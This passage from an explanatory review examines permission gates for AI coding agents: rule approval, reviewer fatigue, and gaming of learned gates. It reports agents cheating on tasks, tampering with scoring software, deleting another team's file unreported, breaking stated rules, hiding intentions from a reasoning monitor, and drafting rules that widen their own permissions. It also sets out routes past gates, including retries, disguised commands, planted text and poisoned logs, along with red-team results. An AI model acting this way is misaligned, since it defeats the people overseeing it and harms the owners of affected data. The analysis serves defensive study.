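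Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without blocking any legitimate action. Only 10 of 35 participants chose that rule. Participants set their rules before the simulated day began, so they could not have known that every such action would be overreach. Someone who approves a rule drawn from a log has more information.

*Options, Not Clicks* tested a gate called ConLeash, which lets users choose how broad a rule to approve. If an agent wants to read one file, the user can allow that file, its folder or a larger part of the project. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with an ordinary "Always Allow" button that covered the whole tool. They also rated their confidence in the scope of their permissions higher with ConLeash, at a median of 5 out of 5 compared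 with 3.

The study measured participants' choices and confidence, but not whether they judged the scope correctly. Confidence is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, because in Yan's experiment all three groups felt equally in control even though one let through much more overreach.

### What older security research adds

Researchers have studied people's rules for phones, servers and programs for much longer than rules for AI agents. Most of these studies show what mistakes people make but don't compare rules with single decisions.

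*ConXsense* (2013), a paper about access control on phones, cites a study in which people wrote rules for sharing their location. Their initial rules were right 59% of the time. After people reviewed actual decisions made under their rules and edited the rules, accuracy rose only to 65%.

Professionals also grant too much access when they are trying to get something working. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* examined what administrators do when a system denies someone access they need. In cases from online forums and mailing lists, 38.1% of the fixes granted more access than they should have. A developer who writes a broad rule to end a series of prompts is in a similar position.

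Experts may also disagree on the right rules. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, asked seven experienced developers to restrict the same program with Seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which operations a program can request. Each developer produced a different solution. More than one of these solutions could be safe, but a reviewer can't count on there being one obvious answer.

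The form of a rule can affect how well people choose it. Schreuders's *Empowering end users to confine their own applications* compared the Linux systems SELinux and AppArmor with one that let users describe a program by the functions it is meant to perform. Users' policies left significantly less exposed to risk with the function-based system, and the programs still worked. But most people still chose "ask" for Yan's categories, which were also in plain language. Clear descriptions may help people choose suitable rules, but people also have to be willing to commit to them.

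None of this research shows that people are inherently better at judging rules than single actions. Asking people to approve rules could still give better results overall, because they would have fewer prompts to read.

### When approving rules catches more

Suppose all dangerous actions are equally bad, and define three quantities:

- c₀ is the share of dangerous actions that a person stops when prompted constantly.
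- c₁ is the share that the person stops when prompts are few.
- s is the share of dangerous actions that an approved allow rule covers.

Actions covered by a rule run without a prompt, so the person has a chance to stop only the remaining share, 1 − s. Approving rules therefore catches more dangerous actions if

c₁(1 − s) > c₀

which is the same as

s < 1 − c₀/c₁

Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 prompts. Suppose people stop 17% of the dangerous actions they review when they have rules (c₁) and 5% when they don't (c₀). Approving rules then stops more dangerous actions as long as the share the rules allow (s) is below about 71%. For example, if the rules allow 30 of 100 dangerous actions, the person stops 17% of the other 70, or about 12, compared with 5 without rules. If the rules allow 80, the person stops only about 3.

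The limit depends heavily on the two catch rates.

| c₀ | c₁ | Rule approval catches more if s is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 17% | 71% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 13.6% | 17% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | No value of s |

The third row uses the testers' overall catch rate for c₀. This may be a fairer comparison for someone who works in short sessions and is not always 50 prompts in, because the 71% applies to long sessions with many prompts.

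The catch rates are also very low. A person who stops 17% of dangerous actions lets 83% through, even with perfect rules. The inequality only shows which of two weak checks is better, and auto mode stopped far more of the same commands than either check would.

How well a person judges rules determines s. A rule that allows every shell command covers nearly all dangerous shell actions, while one that allows only searches of public documentation covers almost none. A rule that allows an interpreter falls in between, depending on how often the agent uses that program for dangerous actions. None of the studies measured s for people's actual rules.

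### Whether fewer prompts restore attention

The calculation assumes that a person who sees fewer prompts would be as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session. Nobody has tested this directly. A developer who has clicked through prompts for months might keep doing so even if only five appear each day.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer whose attention was assumed to depend on the number of prompts. The reviewer makes no mistakes until a threshold number of reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a threshold of 25 reviews and a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 42% got through when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%.

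Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The assumption about a fresh reviewer is also optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

Yan's experiment gives some evidence against the assumption. People who saw only the actions the model referred to them had 10 prompts instead of 18, and every case of overreach still reached them. They stopped 54% of these cases, compared with 60% for people who were asked to approve every action. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the experiment shows no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

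The group that set its own rules did worse still. To apply the inequality to them, we have to add the share of dangerous actions that "never" rules block, d:

share stopped = d + c₁(1 − s − d)

In this group, "never" rules blocked 12.7% of the overreach, "allow" rules permitted 6.1%, and participants refused 33.2% of the rest when prompted. Together, the rules and refusals stopped the 40% shown in the table. To match the people who reviewed every action, participants would have needed to refuse about 58% of the overreach they were asked about. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment can't show why they approved so much.

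A company could measure c₀ and c₁ among its own developers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the person overseeing it notices them. The company could give a random half of its developers narrow allow rules, wait a few weeks, and show all of them the same harmless imitation of a dangerous command.

### What a rule reviewer needs to see

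Giving the reviewer better information can lower s, whether or not attention recovers. Suppose a developer has approved 60 runs of `npm run build` and `npm run lint`, which build the project and check its style. Software now proposes a rule allowing `npm run *`.

The developer first needs to see the cases that the rule matches in a replay of the log. But if all 60 were ordinary, the developer can't learn from them what else the rule allows.

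People can judge a proposed rule more easily when they see near misses, which are actions that differ from the approved ones in one detail and fall just inside or just outside the rule. For example, `npm run *` would allow `npm run deploy`, which might release the software to customers, but not `npm install`. Seeing both would probably lead the developer to replace the asterisk with the names of the two approved scripts.

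The worst action the rule allows is harder to guess from examples. Even a rule that allows only `npm run build` lets an agent run whatever the "build" entry in `package.json` contains, and an agent that can edit that file can put any command there. Most players in Wauters's game approved a command of this kind. The reviewer should also see whether anyone could undo the worst action. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing this in permission prompts, and this information matters even more for a rule that will apply many times.

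Finally, a rule needs an expiry date, because the project and the agent's tools will change. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that researchers had largely overlooked letting users change their policies over time. Commercial agents allow such changes, but the user has to remember that the rule exists. With an expiry date, the user is automatically asked to review the rule, though a very short one would mean frequent prompts again.

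| What to show | For `npm run *` | Has anyone tested it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched cases | 60 runs of `build` and `lint` | For location sharing, where accuracy rose from 59% to 65% |
| Near misses | `npm run deploy` is inside, `npm install` is outside | Apparently not |
| Worst action admitted | Any command the agent writes into `package.json` | Not for agents, but researchers have run user studies of related displays |
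| Expiry date | 30 days | Apparently not |

Those related displays show an administrator what a policy or a policy change would permit. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that summarises the requests a cloud access policy allows, and compares the summaries with the raw policy text in a study of 41 people. *Multiview*, evaluated with 20 people, suggests several ways to fix a refused request and shows how each would affect access across the whole system. Neither tool picks out the single worst action, which is probably what a hurried reviewer most needs to see.

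Giving people more information can also make their reviews less thorough. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A list of 60 matched commands could go unread for the same reasons, so showing a count and the two or three most unusual cases would be better.

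An experiment could test all four items. Researchers would show developers candidate rules, some with this information and some without, and ask which they would approve. They would then list ten new actions for each rule and ask the developers which ones the rule would allow and which ones they would have refused. The answers about what the rule allows would measure how well developers understand its scope, and the answers about what they would have refused would show how often they approve a rule that is too broad.

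## How learned gates can be gamed, and what limits the damage

A log records actions from before anyone had a reason to disguise them. Once a gate starts blocking actions, an outsider who wants to steal data benefits from making the theft look like ordinary work, and an agent trained to finish tasks may drift toward actions the gate allows. The log then becomes a poor guide to later actions.

Spam filters ran into this problem long before AI agents had gates. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tested a standard filter on 2,893 emails, of which 481 were spam. It missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 genuine ones. The researchers then simulated spammers who knew how the filter worked and could make up to 20 small changes to each message, and the filter missed all 481 spam messages. A second filter, which they designed for such changes, missed 93 and blocked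 no genuine email.

The second filter used exact information about what the spammers could change and how difficult each change was for them, which real designers lack. It was less effective against a different kind of change, though it still missed fewer messages than the standard filter (164 versus 408). When both sides kept adapting over several rounds, they never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

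### When changing the appearance pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the general problem with school admissions. Pupils with many books at home tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to choose whom to admit. But parents who learned of this could fill an attic with unread books, which would raise the number without making their children any better prepared.

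In their model, someone whose features are x will change them to y if

G > c(x, y)

where G is the gain from a favourable decision and c(x, y) is the cost of the change.

Suppose a gate scores each action from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles actions that people approved in the past. In the log, all 1,000 harmless actions scored 50 or more and all 100 dangerous ones scored 49 or less, so a cut-off of 50 separates the two groups without error. Now suppose approval is worth 10 units of effort to an attacker and each extra point takes 1 unit, so raising a score by up to 9 points is worthwhile. If 30 of the dangerous actions scored between 41 and 49, all 30 now get through, although they do the same things as before.

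A cut-off of 59 would stop them again, but 100 of the harmless actions scored between 50 and 58.

| Cut-off | Who adapts | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Nobody | 0 of 100 | 0 of 1,000 |
| 50 | Attackers | 30 of 100 | 0 of 1,000 |
| 59 | Attackers | 0 of 100 | 100 of 1,000 |
| 59 | Everyone | 0 of 100 | 0 of 1,000 |

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example in which everyone can adapt, and moving the cut-off from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues assume that only the malicious side adapts, which seems closer to how a gate is used. An agent doing harmless work has little reason to disguise it, so a stricter cut-off will usually cause some false alarms.

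A better remedy is to judge actions by features that are hard to fake. In Hardt and colleagues' example of spam, a criminal can easily reword a message, but removing its link to malicious software would defeat the purpose of sending it. For an agent's actions, the destination of the data is also hard to fake, because an attacker who wants a password needs it to arrive somewhere they can read it.

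Hardt and colleagues prove that this idea works well when each set of features can be given an effort score, and the effort of changing one set into another is the difference between their scores. The designer can then do almost as well as possible by accepting everything above a certain score, and software can learn the right cutoff from labelled examples. Without that restriction on effort, they prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, which means no known efficient method works in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes finding the best classifier as computationally intractable. So a designer can't expect an algorithm that makes any gate robust, and has to work out case by case which features are hard to change.

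Keeping the criteria secret may not prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues warn that secret criteria may leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. A coding agent can work them out even more easily, because the gate usually returns a reason with each refusal.

### Four routes past a gate

A gate can fail in this way without anyone acting maliciously. The main routes differ in who causes the change and what changes.

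| Route | What changes | Does it threaten hand-written rules too? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent treats the gate as an obstacle | The form of the action | Yes, especially rules that match command text |
| An outsider plants text | The agent's goal, and sometimes what the gate reads | Partly, because planted text can't persuade a rule but can redirect the agent |
| Careless or hostile decisions corrupt the log | The examples that software learns from | Only if people write rules by copying the log |
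| The agent drafts rules that govern it | The rule itself | Yes, if the agent can draft or edit them |

Trębacz and colleagues explain that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary like any other obstacle, such as a missing file. OpenAI therefore monitors Codex for attempts to game the reviewer and stops a session after repeated refusals.

That limit matters because each new attempt gives an agent another chance to get past the gate. Suppose that a gate misses 17% of dangerous attempts, as auto mode did on Anthropic's real overeager actions, and that attempts are independent. An agent would get at least one through 43% of the time with three attempts and 98% of the time with 20. Real attempts are less independent, because a gate that has refused an action once will probably refuse a similar one, but the miss rate per action still understates the risk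 from an agent that keeps trying.

Planted text usually works on the agent first, by giving it a harmful goal, but it can also mislead a gate that reads the same text. Less obviously, it can influence a gate that keeps learning. In Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, Brian Sathianathan, a technology executive at Iterate.ai, warns that instructions hidden in documents could gradually shift which data a permission system treats as necessary for a task. Each decision might look like a normal user preference.

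A log can also be misleading without any attacker. The software can't distinguish a tired developer who approves everything from a hostile one who approves the same actions on purpose, because both produce the same entries. AgentGuardian learns from a trial period and assumes that nothing misleading happens during it.

An agent that drafts its own rules, as Codex can when it proposes a command prefix, has a conflict of interest because a wider rule removes more of the prompts that would interrupt its task. A planted instruction could also lead the agent to propose a rule that an attacker will need later. Nothing harmful would be happening when it makes the proposal, so the user would see no cause for concern.

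Promoting a bad rule does more lasting harm than approving a bad action. A model that misses 17% of dangerous actions would let through about 3 of 20 similar ones on average, while an over-broad allow rule that covers them would let through all 20. The rule also removes the prompts where someone might have refused, so no new refusals are logged as evidence against it. If software then counts the allowed actions as approvals, each dangerous action the rule lets through improves its record.

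### How often agents cheat

How much these routes matter depends partly on how inclined agents are to get around checks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the task, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

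| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). With only 25 scenarios, small differences near the top mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest figures is too wide to be due to chance.

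The test measures cheating on tasks, not getting past a permission gate. Both involve passing a check without doing what the check is for, so a model that often does one may well do the other. If so, the choice of agent could matter more than the quality of the gate. Suppose each act of cheating produced one dangerous action and a gate missed 17% of those actions. In 1,000 runs, between one and two dangerous actions would get past the gate with GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 107 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

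Telling an agent the rules doesn't reliably stop it from breaking them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models broke explicit rules in its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to cheat. It used a model to search the records, and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

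A refusal may also fail to stop the behaviour it targets. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The experiments concern cheating on tasks, but they suggest that a gate's record of blocked actions could give ideas to agents working together, so it may be safer to deny them access to that record.

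*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in the listed incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, people can list only the incidents they notice, and an agent that had erased its traces would be less likely to appear.

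OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

### Attacks on auto mode and Auto-review

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The three sets of attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

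The strengthened classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks that it had previously missed, but it also let through about 2% of those it used to catch. Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out result matters more, because Anthropic could have improved the combined figure just by fixing misses on the attacks it had seen.

But the test doesn't show what would happen if attackers adapted to the new version. To compare the two versions, Apollo ran the same held-out attacks on both, so those attacks weren't a response to the improvements. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless actions the strengthened classifier blocked. It warns that the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

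Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. The testers used 72 scenarios that they had withheld from Anthropic and ran each one ten times, in July 2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the gate | Attacks that succeeded with the gate |
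| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude models, with auto mode as the gate | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Auto-review as the gate | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero gives almost no evidence about auto mode, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. If three Claude models each faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successes, so a much worse gate could have produced the same zero.

The Codex result is more informative about gates. Successful attacks fell 69%, from about 137 to 42 in 720 attempts. That reduction is useful, but the protection is far from complete. The results also don't allow a fair comparison between the two companies, because the testers developed their attacks against an older Claude model, used their own browser software in place of either company's, and tested a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced.

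OpenAI's own test results were more favourable. In April 2026, Auto-review refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included other categories, such as destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer let the remaining cases through mostly because they weren't serious enough to refuse.

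OpenAI also had people and AI systems look for ways to mislead Auto-review, and they found some. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI is fixing these cases but doesn't expect such a reviewer to ever give firm guarantees. They also warn that the reviewer offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks.

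### What bad labels did to VEPA

VEPA, which activates its own rules once enough labelled cases support them, is a good system for testing the effects of corrupted logs. Nguyen and colleagues corrupted its labels in two tests. In one, they flipped each label with a probability of 10%. In the other, they concentrated the false labels on cases of prompt injection, as a hostile user might. The table shows F1 scores for VEPA and for two systems that store lessons in ordinary language.

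| System | Correct labels | 10% of labels flipped at random | False labels on prompt-injection cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VEPA | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

VEPA had the highest score in every column, and Nguyen and colleagues credit its checks with filtering out unreliable changes. But with random label errors, VEPA's score fell by 0.05, compared with 0.04 for LiSA and 0.01 for AGrail. VEPA stayed ahead because its score was higher to begin with, so these figures don't show that it resists bad labels any better than the other two.

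The random-error scores also cover only the actions that VEPA's active rules decided, so they may miss part of the damage. If 10% of labels are false, even a perfect rule will appear wrong about 10% of the time, twice VEPA's limit for activation. Such a rule has only about a one-in-four chance of receiving no false labels in its first 13 cases. Many good rules would therefore activate late or lose their active status, and the gate would have to refer more actions to a model or a person.

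With hostile labels, the best competitor scored 0.81, only 0.02 below VEPA. That competitor was neither LiSA nor AGrail, so it was presumably one of the two older rule-learning algorithms in the comparison. The overall score is also a weak measure of a targeted attack. If an attacker corrupts the labels for prompt injection, a gate could fail badly on those cases while doing well on the rest.

### Hiding the agent's explanations

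Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's prose, so the agent can't persuade it with arguments. But the agent can still change how an action looks, because it writes the command that the classifier judges.

A gate with so little to read may also lack facts it needs, such as who owns a job that the agent wants to cancel. The best solution so far is to get those facts from a source the agent can't edit, as Anthropic did in response to Apollo's attacks. This also follows from the theory, because an agent can simply describe a public repository as private, but can't easily make it private and still publish the data.

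### Prohibitions that no learned rule can override

A fixed prohibition limits the damage corrupted learning can do, because no learned rule can permit the prohibited action, however many approvals a log contains. Sathianathan makes a similar point about regulated industries, where legal requirements must override patterns learned from users, even if users would prefer otherwise.

Claude Code's deny rules are a stronger version of this defence than auto mode's hard block on sending confidential data outside. Ordinary software enforces the deny rules, while the hard block relies on a model, which can fail to detect that an action would send such data.

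VEPA's drafting model can delete or rewrite any rule, including a refusal, and only the score for preserving correct decisions discourages this. If false labels make an old refusal look mistaken, the score will no longer protect that refusal. A company could fix this by marking some refusals as permanent. VEPA's existing conflict check would then reject every allow rule that overlapped with one of them.

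Somebody has to think of each fixed prohibition, so they work better for a short list of disasters, such as publishing customer data, than for the long list of ordinary mistakes.

### Separating the proposer from the approver

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer has a narrower job than the agent, which makes its decisions easier to test and improve. The reviewer also isn't under the same pressure to finish the task. VEPA also separates verifying a rule from activating it.

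Separation helps most when an agent drafts its own rules. At a minimum, the agent shouldn't be able to edit the file that contains them. But a separate reviewer built on a model similar to the agent's may be fooled by the same planted text, and a user who clicks "yes" to every proposed prefix adds no protection. In OpenAI's evaluations, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user intended. A company that upgrades its agent but keeps an old reviewer may therefore weaken its gate even if its rules stay the same.

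### Independent labels

Agreement between two judges can filter out many errors before software learns from a log, but only if the judges are careful. AgentTrust's two-judge condition filtered its precedents this way.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If two such testers judged every command independently, both would approve about 75% of the dangerous ones. A second careless label therefore helps much less than one label from someone with time to investigate, such as a security specialist who reviews a random sample.

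Recording who supplied each label would also help, because VEPA counts 13 approvals from one person the same as 13 approvals from 13 people. Requiring support from several people would make it harder for one tired or hostile user to activate a rule, but it would slow learning in small teams.

### Held-out attack sets

The best way for a gate's designers to avoid overestimating it is to test it on attacks they have never seen. Without Apollo's held-out set, nobody could have told whether Anthropic had improved the classifier in general or only patched particular attacks. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test cases private so that they stay out of models' training data.

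These sets don't make a gate safer by themselves, and they become less reliable with use. Each time designers change a gate in response to its score, they learn a little about the hidden attacks, even if they never read them. Attackers also change their methods. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammers kept changing their messages as the filter changed, so testing on old messages would have made the filter look better than it was in every round. Testers therefore need to try new attacks on the current version of a gate and give equal attention to the harmless actions it blocks, because otherwise a designer could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

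### Withdrawing rules

Withdrawing a bad rule limits how long it can do harm. VEPA withdraws a rule automatically when later cases contradict it, but takes longer to do so as the rule gains supporting cases. A rule with 13 supporting cases loses its active status after one contradicting case. By the same calculation, a rule with 1,000 supporting cases stays active until slightly more than 50 cases contradict it. If only half of the actions get labels, the rule will make about 100 mistakes before it loses active status.

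This is reasonable for small mistakes, since a rule that is right 95% of the time may be worth keeping, but it is dangerous for an over-broad rule. A rule that allows every push to a shared server could build up a long record from ordinary pushes, and that record would then keep the rule active while an attacker used it to publish confidential code. A safer design would suspend a rule after one serious mistake, whatever its record, and have a person decide whether to narrow it.

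Someone also has to notice the mistake, either by checking a sample of the actions the rule allowed or by discovering the damage. Withdrawing the rule can't undo a leak, so the most serious actions should depend on a fixed prohibition or a careful person rather than on a learned rule that someone can switch off later.
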